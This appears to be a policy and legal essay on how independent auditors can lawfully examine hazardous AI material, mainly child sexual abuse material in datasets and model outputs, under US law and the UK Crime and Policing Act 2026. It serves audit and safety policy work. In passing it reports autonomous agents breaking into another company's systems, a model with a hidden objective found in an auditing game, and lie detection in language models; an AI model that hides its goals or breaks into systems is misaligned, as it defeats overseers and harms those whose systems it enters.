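# How independent auditors can examine dangerous AI datasets and outputs lawfully and safely

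## What auditors need to see, and why holding it can be dangerous

In an independent AI audit, a person or body outside the developer tests a system or checks the developer's claims about it. Most of the material auditors ask for is merely confidential, but some of it is illegal to hold or would help someone do serious harm. For example, a company might claim that its image model's training set contains no child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of child sexual abuse, whether recorded by a camera or generated by AI. An auditor would naturally start by downloading the set and looking through it. If the company is wrong, the auditor now has CSAM on a hard drive and may have committed an offence.

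404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, after he uploaded a widely used training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he stayed locked out for months. LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers have used to train image generators, also poses this risk. It is a list of links to pictures, as Gizmodo explains, so the legal danger begins when someone downloads the pictures. According to 404 Media, Stanford researchers concluded that a copy of the dataset with its pictures downloaded, even in late 2023, would contain thousands of illegal images.

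*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gathers evidence on whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the relevant standards. This includes verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as that a developer filtered its data before training, and evaluation, which measures a property of a system or company, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions. An auditor can sometimes verify a narrow claim about hazardous material (data or model output that is illegal to hold, or that would give real help to someone planning serious harm) without seeing any of it, but open-ended evaluation tends to require more access.

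### Training data, test sets and outputs

Auditors need to see training data to check a developer's claims about what went into a model, such as that it removed CSAM from an image set or kept weapons-related papers out of a language model's text. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to the data lets an auditor trace a fault to its source and look for poisoning, in which an outsider plants data to change what the model learns.

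Such checks can find illegal material even in datasets used to build safety tools. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* concerns NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build detectors of sexually explicit content. The centre, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline, combined image matching with manual review and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. It did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher. For the same reason, finding nothing would have supported only the claim that NudeNet contained no known CSAM.

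Even a training set free of CSAM would not prove that a model cannot produce it. A model can combine innocent pictures of children with adult sexual content that it learnt from separate images, a problem that Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call concept fusion. Auditors therefore need evidence beyond the training data to determine what the model does.

When a developer reports that its model scored below some danger threshold on questions about biological weapons, an auditor needs the questions, reference answers and scoring rules to judge whether the score supports the developer's interpretation. The auditor may also need to compare the test with the training data, because a model trained on the questions will give a misleading score. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the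 underlying flaw. The test set therefore needs protection from the developer as well as the public, and for biological weapons the answer key is itself hazardous. No standard test set exists for CSAM, Kale and colleagues note, because it is illegal to access the images it would contain.

By prompting a system, an auditor can learn what it can do and whether its refusals hold up under pressure. Logs of past use are evidence of what the system did when customers used it and whether the company's filters caught it. Prompting can create a legal problem because a successful test creates the hazardous material. Deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, and Kale and colleagues report that developers either test substitute concepts or avoid this kind of testing altogether. Logs may contain users' private messages alongside anything dangerous. Brundage and colleagues still recommend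 random sampling of logs, at the highest levels of assurance, as one way to detect a company that is withholding evidence.

### Four reasons for restriction

Companies usually refuse access on commercial grounds, and much of the work on secure auditing addresses that refusal. Trade secrets are easier to handle in one respect, because the company owns them and can share them under a non-disclosure agreement. Hazardous material raises four problems that the company cannot solve just by agreeing to share it.

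An auditor who possesses child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be committing a crime. Neither a locked room nor a contract gives the auditor legal authority to hold it, because private parties cannot authorise each other to break the criminal law. Either a statute must authorise the auditor, or somebody who already has authority must do the part of the work that requires the files. In the United States, according to Kale and colleagues, that means the police or a hotline, a body with authority to receive and process reports of CSAM. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American hotline, and the Internet Watch Foundation is its British counterpart. Hotlines can give other institutions narrow, secure access for building detection tools, but they are not allowed to generate CSAM to test whether a model can produce it. The police are allowed to, but they may lack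 the money or the technical skill. Developers are mostly in the same position as auditors. They must report and retain the CSAM they find, but those duties do not obviously entitle them to show it to an auditor.

Other information is lawful to own but dangerous to spread. The standard example is a set of weapons questions with correct answers. Legal permission does not help here, because a leak from an authorised auditor would do as much damage as any other leak. It helps to limit circulation to a few readers, vetted in advance, who have good security and are careful about what they publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how they think attackers might use their models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public cannot check claims that rest on those details, so it is more important that some auditor can check them.

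Access to classified or export-controlled material depends on who the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues point out that law or custom often protects model outputs in fields such as nuclear technology, and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A government can permit access by granting a security clearance or an export licence, but an international audit team with excellent security may still have to exclude some of its members. These permissions do not apply to other kinds of material. Kale and colleagues stress that access to CSAM does not depend on clearance levels, so a clearance for nuclear secrets gives an auditor no right to examine images suspected of being CSAM.

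Finally, viewing the material can itself do harm. Exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and Kale and colleagues extend this concern from content moderators and police to people who test AI models. Viewing also matters to the person pictured. The NudeNet review found more than 120 images of identified or known victims, and Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers were concerned that the LAION images reinforced the earlier abuse of real victims who appear in them repeatedly. Blurring and counselling protect the viewer but do little for the child, who has an interest in fewer people looking at all. Letting software do as much of the examination as possible would serve that interest.

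One set of files can raise several of these problems at once. A statute that let an auditor hold CSAM would make possession legal, but it would not reduce the harm to staff and victims. A clearance might let an auditor read a classified weapons test, but the auditor would still need to keep the answers from leaking.

### Access to the system

The terms that auditors and developers now use to negotiate access come largely from Casper and colleagues. They took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" themselves.

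- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs, and no more.
- White-box access opens the full system: its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), its internal activity as it processes an input, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access covers everything partway.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

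Under this scheme, an auditor with every weight of an image model still cannot evaluate its training set, because the data belongs to a separate category. But the glossary of Brundage and colleagues counts training data as part of white-box access, citing Casper and colleagues for the term. An audit contract that promises "white-box access" might or might not include the dataset, so the parties would do well to name it explicitly.

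*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model through an interface did not. This is decent evidence that querying alone can miss important things, but the comparison cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered, because the successful team had both.

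Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors should decide which claim to test before asking for access, because the most useful kind of access depends on the claim. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and their level of access to the target model's internals. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access when estimating unfairness between two groups. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that swaps in a false response. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. These results don't show how much hazardous training data an auditor needs, because "data" in the experiments means the number of queries, and the fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers trained by the researchers.

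### Access to the material

Black-box and white-box describe which part of a system an auditor can reach. For hazardous material, it matters just as much whether the auditor sees the files, runs a program on them or keeps a copy. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction with what they call de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. Extending this idea to datasets, tests and logs gives four levels of access.

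| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can verify | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived result only | A count, a score or a yes-or-no answer from whoever ran the check | Whether the result fits the developer's claim, on the word of whoever ran the check | Little from a single total; more from many overlapping totals or from a list of individual files |
| Code-to-data access | Checked results from a program that the auditor wrote and the holder ran | Anything that the auditor can express as a program | Whatever the program copies into its results, by design or by accident |
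| Inspection-only access | A view of the material where the holder keeps it, with no copy to take away | Whether labels, answers and context are right, including faults that nobody thought to program for | What the auditor remembers or writes down |
| Retained copy | The material itself | All of the above, with repeat tests, later methods and second opinions | Everything, through theft, loss or carelessness |

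A derived result such as a bare total is usually harmless, but a list of the addresses of matching files would lead a reader straight to them. The Stanford Internet Observatory sent the addresses it found in LAION-5B to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, according to its paper *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

Code-to-data access lets the auditor control the method. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors receive mock copies of the model and the data, develop their tests on these without restriction, and then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. The results can still reveal parts of the model or data. Casper and colleagues warn that certain internal calculations may let a recipient reconstruct a model's weights, and Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data through ordinary query interfaces. Somebody therefore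 has to check the results. If the developer does this, it can also block an embarrassing finding, and Casper and colleagues want a process for adjudicating such disputes.

Inspection in person lets an auditor follow up on surprises, but the terms of the visit can remove most of that advantage. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers worked to seven questions the parties had agreed beforehand, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. Inspection also leaves two of the problems above unsolved, because the holder must still have a right to the material and the inspector must still look at it.

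Keeping a copy is the most useful option for science but also the least safe. Other researchers can repeat the work, and the auditor can re-examine the files when better detection tools arrive, but nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre's notice led to the removal of the identified images from the site that distributed the dataset, but not from the hard drives of people who had already downloaded them, some of whom presumably still do not know they have them.

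None of the four levels, not even the retained copy, establishes that the dataset the auditor sees is the one the developer used. A company could train on a dirty dataset and show the auditor a clean one. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that a company has not left out anything material. Their two highest levels of assurance would have to solve this problem, and they do not consider those levels technically or organisationally feasible yet.

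## United States law on viewing, holding and generating child abuse images

None of the main federal CSAM offences has a defence for research or auditing. Congress has shielded a few organisations from liability while they do particular jobs, such as receiving reports of abuse, but an outside auditor is usually not one of them. The offences are in several sections of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal law, and the penalties differ for viewing an image, sharing it and generating one with a prompt.

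### Images that already exist

Section 2252A of the U.S. Code is the main rule on receiving and possessing CSAM, which federal law still calls "child pornography". A person who knowingly receives or distributes it faces 5 to 20 years in prison for a first offence. The maximum for knowing possession is 10 years, or 20 if an image shows a prepubescent child or a child under 12. The same maximums apply to someone who knowingly "accesses with intent to view", so an auditor who knowingly opens an abuse image on the developer's own computer may commit the same offence as one who keeps a copy.

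The word "knowingly" in section 2252A protects people who download a dataset without knowing that it contains CSAM. Mark Russo, the app developer whom Google locked out of his accounts, reportedly did not know what his dataset contained, which would be a strong defense to a possession charge. Google could still lock him out because the statute limits criminal prosecution, not a company's choice of customers. An auditor would have a weaker defense than Russo, because someone who downloads a dataset to check it for CSAM already suspects that it might contain some, and knows that it does once the first match is confirmed.

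Section 2252A provides a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. This might help someone who opens a bad email attachment, but an audit of a dataset like NudeNet could turn up hundreds of images. The defence also fails if the defendant keeps an image or lets anyone outside law enforcement see it, so an auditor could not save the evidence or ask a colleague for a second opinion. On a literal reading, a report to NCMEC alone would not be enough, because NCMEC is a private non-profit. The defence does not apply to a charge of receiving the images, which downloading them usually involves.

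A defendant can also argue that everyone in the picture was an adult, or that nobody used a real child to make it. Neither argument depends on why the defendant had the picture, so an auditor with a good reason for having it would have to rely on a prosecutor choosing not to bring charges. That would not prevent a civil suit, because section 2252A lets anyone aggrieved by a violation sue for damages.

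### Images that a model makes

Section 2256 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, divides child pornography into images whose production involved a real child in sexually explicit conduct, computer-generated images indistinguishable from these, and images created or altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaging in such conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows a real child. This test excludes drawings and cartoons, but photorealistic output from an image model can meet it.

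In 1996 Congress banned sexually explicit pictures of what "appears to be" a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the ban was unconstitutional where it covered pictures made without actual minors. In 2003 Congress replaced it with the narrower "indistinguishable" test and rewrote the section 2252A defences in the same law.

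A tester whose prompt produced an image of a wholly invented child could therefore argue that it involved no actual minor, but relying on this argument would be risky. It isn't available for images of identifiable children, and a tester cannot know in advance whether a generated face will resemble a child in the training data. The wording also doesn't settle whether an image from a model trained on photographs of real children "was produced using" those children.

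Even if that argument succeeded, prosecutors could still use section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, and certain graphic depictions that lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The depiction can be of any visual kind, and the child need not exist. Knowingly producing such an image carries the same 5 to 20 years in prison as receiving CSAM under section 2252A.

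Section 1466A has its own defence for people with fewer than three images, but it covers only possession. An auditor who prompts a model once, gets one illegal image, deletes it immediately and tells the police would have a defence to possessing the image but not to making it. The auditor might still argue that an image made for safety research has scientific value. That argument is possible under the statute's wording, but the wording concerns the value of the depiction rather than the motive for making it, and a court would consider the argument only after prosecutors had brought charges.

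Section 1466A also criminalises attempts, so an auditor could be prosecuted for a prompt that the model refuses, even though auditors need to test whether models refuse such prompts. Working offline probably would not help. The federal offence requires a connection to interstate or foreign commerce, but it is enough that the image was produced using materials that had crossed a state or national border, as most computers have.

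### Reporting, preserving and sharing

Auditors do not have the reporting duties that Section 2258A places on companies that run electronic communication or remote computing services (U.S. Code, 2022). These providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones.

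Providers have no duty to search, however. A developer that never screens its training data may never learn of material it would have to report, so an auditor can infer very little about the data from an absence of reports. The auditor would learn more from the developer's screening records, if there are any.

After a report, the provider must preserve the contents for a year and may keep them longer to reduce online child exploitation. An auditor could use these files to check whether the company's filters had worked. But the provider must limit staff access to what preservation requires, and may disclose the contents of a report only to law enforcement, to NCMEC or as necessary to respond to legal process. NCMEC may share reports with law enforcement, with providers for limited purposes, and in response to legal process. Neither set of permitted recipients includes auditors, so a contract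 with the developer would not give an auditor access, though a court order might.

Even hash values, short codes that identify particular known images, are hard for an outsider to get. Section 2258C of the U.S. Code, *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements*, allows NCMEC to give providers hashes but not the images themselves, and providers may use the hashes solely to stop online child exploitation. An auditor that is not a provider has no right to the hashes under this section, so in practice someone else may have to compare the files against them.

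Congress protects providers and NCMEC when they carry out these duties. Section 2258B of the U.S. Code bars civil claims and criminal charges in any federal or state court over a provider's reporting or preservation work. The provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct or acts with malice or reckless disregard. Section 2258D, *Limited liability for NCMEC*, gives NCMEC similar protection for its CyberTipline work. Neither section has a general exception for research or auditing. Showing a preserved image to an auditor is neither reporting nor preserving it, so a provider that did so could not safely rely on the immunity.

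The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, comes closest to giving outside technical firms a legal status. It extended immunity to vendors that NCMEC hires and designates to support some of its statutory duties. A vendor that stores or transfers the images must follow the federal cybersecurity framework, minimise the number of employees who can access them and use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent. It must also undergo an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems found. A vendor loses its immunity if it is negligent, which is a stricter standard than the one for providers.

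An auditor could conceivably work as an NCMEC vendor, but a vendor loses its immunity if it acts for a purpose unrelated to NCMEC's work. A contract to check a developer's claims for the developer's customers would probably not qualify for immunity. The security conditions for vendors would still be a sensible starting point for any future law on auditors.

### Who may access, match, train and generate

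Kale and colleagues tabulate whether each of four groups may, in practice, access CSAM, access hashes of it, train a model on it or generate it. The general public may do none of these. AI developers and providers may access hashes but generally may not do the rest. Hotlines may do everything except generate CSAM. Law enforcement may do all four.

Kale and colleagues write, however, that companies may in certain cases be allowed to extract embeddings from CSAM they detect on their own platforms and use the embeddings to train detection tools. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an image, and it can help a classifier recognise similar images. A developer would need to work with the police or a hotline to get direct access to the images.

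The table has no column for independent auditors. An auditor that is not a developer, a hotline or a police force presumably belongs with the general public, and so has less access than the company it is auditing. The table is an interpretation by a group of computer scientists and child-safety specialists, and no court has to follow it, though it fits the wording of the statutes fairly well.

The table also shows a gap in who can test a model. Hotlines may not prompt for CSAM. The police may, but they can be short of money or skill. Frontier developers have plenty of both but lack the legal authority. A police force could borrow specialists from a developer, but the specialists would want written assurance about their own legal position before they started.

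Several less direct methods raise problems under the same law. Researchers can sometimes make a model reproduce images from its training set, which would help an auditor find out whether the set contained CSAM, but Kale and colleagues point out that current techniques would require prompting the model for CSAM. They also warn that merely seeking out models that offenders have already trained on CSAM, in order to study them, may put researchers at risk. Auditors can use lawful substitutes for some of these tests, but a substitute is useful only if its results also apply to the real case.

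### How the legal risk affects testing

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system do what its developer wants to prevent. The most direct research on how the law affects red teaming for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a 2025 Stanford study by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu, which covers the views of educators, platforms, law enforcement, legislators and victims. Kale and colleagues relied on it when they reported that some developers avoid such tests.

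In Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to anticipate have no such limits. A company may face legal risk for testing how unsafe its current model is, even if it sincerely wants to make the model safer.

Legal risk also affects specialist charities. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review CSAM. Even when this arrangement works, it slows development, which depends on quick rounds of testing and correction.

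Few companies publicly discuss their testing, so its extent is hard to know. Mithani suggests that they may fear the legal consequences of discussing it. Anthropic told her that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details of the method. Kale and colleagues reviewed the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found a reported evaluation for CSAM only for OpenAI's two Sora models. Five of the 14 had no model card, the standard public document on a model's properties. Companies may still have run tests that they did not document. Fear of prosecution could explain the lack of disclosure, but so could neglect or a reluctance to tell offenders where the weak points are.

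This evidence makes it plausible that the law deters testing, though much of it is testimony from people who want the law changed. It does not show how many more tests companies would run without the legal risk, or whether they would let outsiders run them.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour so that technology companies can red team their models for CSAM. It would protect them from punishment for good-faith testing within set rules. She gives the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote, as an example of how a short bill on a technical point can attract wide support.

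She also mentions some quicker options. The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute such testing, much as it announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute. A president could issue an executive order. Either could end with a change of policy, as President Biden's executive orders on AI did within days of President Trump taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work at scale. A comfort letter would still leave state prosecutors and civil claimants free to act.

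States have started to make their own exceptions. Mithani reports that Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM includes one for adversarial testing, but a state exception does not protect against federal charges. OpenAI's policy blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), recommends state safe harbours for good-faith work that includes detection, reporting, safety research and red teaming. It also asks for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming" at the federal level, in collaboration with the Justice Department.

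Another bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), deals with training data. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it as S. 2381 on 22 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets gathered by automated scraping. Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would gain limited protection from legal action.

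Finally, Kale and colleagues ask policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to evaluate whether models can generate CSAM. Theirs is the only proposal here that starts with outside evaluators.

| Proposal | Who would have protection | For which acts | Against which liability | Would it reach independent auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn's federal safe harbour | Technology companies, possibly limited to their employees and contractors | Red teaming models for CSAM | Prosecution | Under the limited version, only with a contract from the company |
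| Justice Department comfort letter | Whoever the letter covers | Red teaming models for CSAM | Federal prosecution, while the letter stands | If the department includes them |
| OpenAI's state safe harbours | Mainly providers | Detection, reporting, preservation, safety research and red teaming | Liability under state law | Unclear |
| OpenAI's federal request | Not specified | Good-faith red teaming with images | Not specified | Unclear |
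| S. 2381 | Developers and data collectors | Finding, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped training data | A "cause of action", which probably means civil claims | Not as auditors |
| Vetted evaluators, from Kale and colleagues | Approved institutions | Evaluating whether models can generate CSAM | Not specified | Yes, with approval |

The protection in S. 2381 applies to a "cause of action", a term that lawyers normally use for civil claims, whereas the existing immunity for providers expressly covers any "civil claim or criminal charge". A developer that found CSAM while following the NIST framework might therefore be safe from a lawsuit but could still be prosecuted under section 2252A. An auditor would not get even the civil protection unless it also specialised in collecting and preparing training data. The bill would not cover datasets built without automated scraping, and it would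 not protect someone who tests a model's outputs.

OpenAI's proposals are broader, but they could leave independent auditors worse off. Besides a safe harbour, the company recommends that states clearly criminalise attempts to produce CSAM, including deliberate prompts that a model blocks. This makes sense for offenders who keep probing a system until something gets through, but an outside auditor's prompts could look identical. OpenAI presents the safe harbour as protection for providers. If a legislature took that literally and also adopted the attempt offence, the company's own testers would be protected, but independent auditors would risk prosecution. A legislature could avoid this by naming independent testers in the safe harbour.

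### Abusers and careless companies

Under any testing exception, someone who wants to create CSAM could claim to be testing. According to Mithani, Pfefferkorn would address this by granting immunity only to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. This would make it harder for a stranger to invent an excuse after an arrest, but it would also let the company decide who may examine its model. An academic who suspected that the company was ignoring a problem could not test the suspicion without its permission, which it would have strong reasons to refuse.

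Employment is also a weak test of trustworthiness, because almost anyone can set up a small AI company and hire themselves. Vetting by a public authority seems better, because the authority could reject a dubious applicant who had a genuine job and approve an auditor whom the developer would rather keep out. The United Kingdom has chosen this approach with its power to authorise testers. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that access for vetted institutions would still require governance to prevent misuse, leaks and harm from exposure to the material.

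The other objection is that a safe harbour would excuse careless companies. Pfefferkorn has heard a version of this in Congress, where some people feel that making red teaming safer would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. She replies that tens of millions of people use these companies' models every day, so making the models safer benefits the public. OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome, says that a safe harbour should not shield negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. S. 2381 is more forgiving, because it would still protect a company after ordinary negligence, though not after gross negligence or recklessness. For work with CSAM, the negligence standard that Congress already applies to NCMEC's vendors seems better, because a badly secured test could spread new abuse images.

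Congress could also write a safe harbour that protects testing but not what a company does with the results. If a developer tested a model, learned that it readily produces CSAM and released it anyway, the test would be protected but the developer would still be fully liable for the release. The law would need careful wording, because a company might argue that a vague term such as "safety work" covers the release too.

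## Authorised testers under the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States towards letting vetted outsiders test models for CSAM. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create a legal defence for testers the minister has authorised. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but section 111 protects no testers until ministers use it, and they do not appear to have done so by the end of November.

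British testers need a defence because UK law covers AI-generated images more plainly than US law does. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that in 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A tester therefore cannot argue that the child was invented. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 separately bans possession, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers some images that do not look like photographs. A lawyer quoted in the article thinks it may be unclear which Act applies to a highly realistic but recognisably synthetic image. This would matter less to an authorised tester, because the new defence can cover all of these offences.

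### From regulations to a defence

A tester would get protection in four steps:

1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that set out the defence, after consulting the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within their legislatures' powers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft.
2. The Secretary of State authorises a person, which can mean an organisation, to carry out "technology testing activities".
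3. The Secretary of State attaches conditions, which can be in the regulations or specific to the tester.
4. If prosecutors charge the tester with one of the offences listed in section 112, the tester can use the defence on whatever terms the regulations set.

Technology testing activities are those "carried out in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology" for either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or to help create it. This would cover testing a model that offenders appear to have retrained on abuse images. The second is to test whether the technology can be used in that way, whatever its maker intended, which would cover testing an ordinary commercial image generator. "Prohibited material" means anything that could be the subject of a listed offence.

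The list covers more than CSAM. The bill already had a power to authorise testing for CSAM, and the government replaced it with one that also covered extreme pornography, advice on grooming, and intimate images shared or made without consent, so a tester could examine a chatbot's text as well as an image model's pictures. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained the change to the opposition in November 2025, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

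| Offences concerning | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other prohibited images of children | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image generators made or adapted for CSAM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice or guidance on sexually abusing children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme pornography, including images of strangulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
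| Intimate images of adults | Sharing, creating and requesting | Disclosing or threatening to disclose | No |
| Obscene material | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Section 112 also lists the offence of sending indecent messages over a public communications network. This could matter to an auditor who tests a model remotely.

With a defence in place, an auditor could ask a model for CSAM directly and count how often the model produced it, instead of testing a substitute concept. The offence of adapting a model to produce CSAM is also on the list, so the regulations could let a tester find out how easily an offender could retrain a safe model. Without that second test, a good score on the first would be weak evidence that a model is safe if people can download and alter it. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body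 that tests advanced models, warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse.

### Conditions, fees and ministerial discretion

The regulations may let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation or its conditions. They may also make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable only by a fine, and require testers to pay fees that recover the government's costs. Those costs include monitoring as well as processing applications, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Such fees might matter to a university team or a small charity, though they would be negligible for a large developer.

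In the memorandum, the government gives several reasons for leaving so much to regulations. Suitable testers will change over time, and a delay in authorising a new one could leave a dangerous model untested. The conditions are likely to be technical, and AI changes too quickly for Parliament to set them in an Act. Ministers also wanted to be able to introduce a criminal penalty for authorised testers who seriously breach the safety conditions. Parliament votes on the regulations because they create a defence to grave offences, but it does not vote on individual authorisations, which the government compares to contracts.

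These are good reasons for keeping technical detail out of the Act, but weaker ones for leaving out the criteria for choosing testers. Section 111 does not say what an applicant must show, whether the minister must give reasons for a refusal, or whether anyone must publish a list of authorised testers. It does not mention appeals either, although section 110, on pornography websites, allows regulations to provide for them. The regulations could perhaps fill these gaps. If they do not, an auditor who has embarrassed a large developer or the government would depend heavily on a minister's goodwill.

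The same centralisation concerned a committee of the Scottish Parliament, because the Parliament could have created its own defence to the Scottish offences. The committee's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the UK government's argument that separate powers could produce different criteria and safeguards, leaving testers unsure of the law. The government also rejected a requirement for Scottish consent because it might slow the scheme down. The committee replied that the legislatures could achieve the same consistency by coordinating separate regulations. It accepted the power in principle, but noted that the Scottish Parliament would have no formal chance to scrutinise its use. A single authorisation is more convenient for a tester with offices in London and Edinburgh.

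The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives some idea of what the conditions will cover. In it, ministers promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI says that it and the Home Office will consult industry, child safety organisations, law enforcement and academics. These safeguards do not settle whether a tester may tell the public that a model failed, which matters a great deal for an independent audit.

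### What was in force in late 2026

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112 came into force two months later. Their commencement allowed ministers to start making regulations but did not itself create a defence.

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packageable things*, a list of instruments laid under the Act, had four entries on 8 August, all setting up barred and advisory lists for police bodies. On 28 November, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* had one entry, on trusted organisations that report intimate images. Neither list includes testing regulations. The November list leaves out finished business, so such regulations could in theory have been laid and dealt with between those dates, but this seems unlikely because both Houses must approve them. The government also does not appear to have published draft regulations,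 opened a public consultation on them or named an authorised tester.

However, ministers' November 2025 announcement named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, as candidates. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". According to the memorandum, the minister could also choose somebody inside a government department. A commercial audit firm or university could qualify under the Act's wording, but the government's examples include neither.

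Some of the listed offences are not in force yet either. The offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator still had no start date in an August 2026 copy of the Act. Other listed offences already affect testers. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or requesting one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026. Testing image models has therefore become legally riskier while testers wait for a defence.

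### Does a training dataset count as technology?

An auditor who wants to check that a developer removed CSAM from its training data probably could not rely on section 111. The auditor would need one of the two statutory purposes, and both concern the creation of prohibited material rather than its presence in a dataset. This obstacle would remain even if a court accepted that a dataset is a "technology", a term the Act does not define. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, for example, searched NudeNet only for existing images. A British auditor doing the same work would presumably need another legal basis.

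The argument is stronger when the dataset is part of a model test. An auditor investigating whether someone adapted a model to produce CSAM would want to know what that person trained it on, and section 111 covers work done "in connection with" testing. Saved outputs might qualify for the same reason. But the image-generator offence applies to any "thing", including "information in electronic form", whereas section 111 uses the narrower-sounding "technology", which counts against reading section 111 broadly. The regulations could specify whether authorised testers may inspect training data, and auditors should ask for this in any consultation.

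It is also unclear whom one authorisation would protect. If an auditor sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may end up holding the illegal images. Authorising the auditor might not protect the developer or a cloud company that owns the machines. The regulations could cover everyone who assists an authorised tester, or the minister could authorise each party. Without such protection, the developer would have a good legal reason to refuse the test. Either way, authorisation gives the auditor no right to demand the model.

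### Servers and staff abroad

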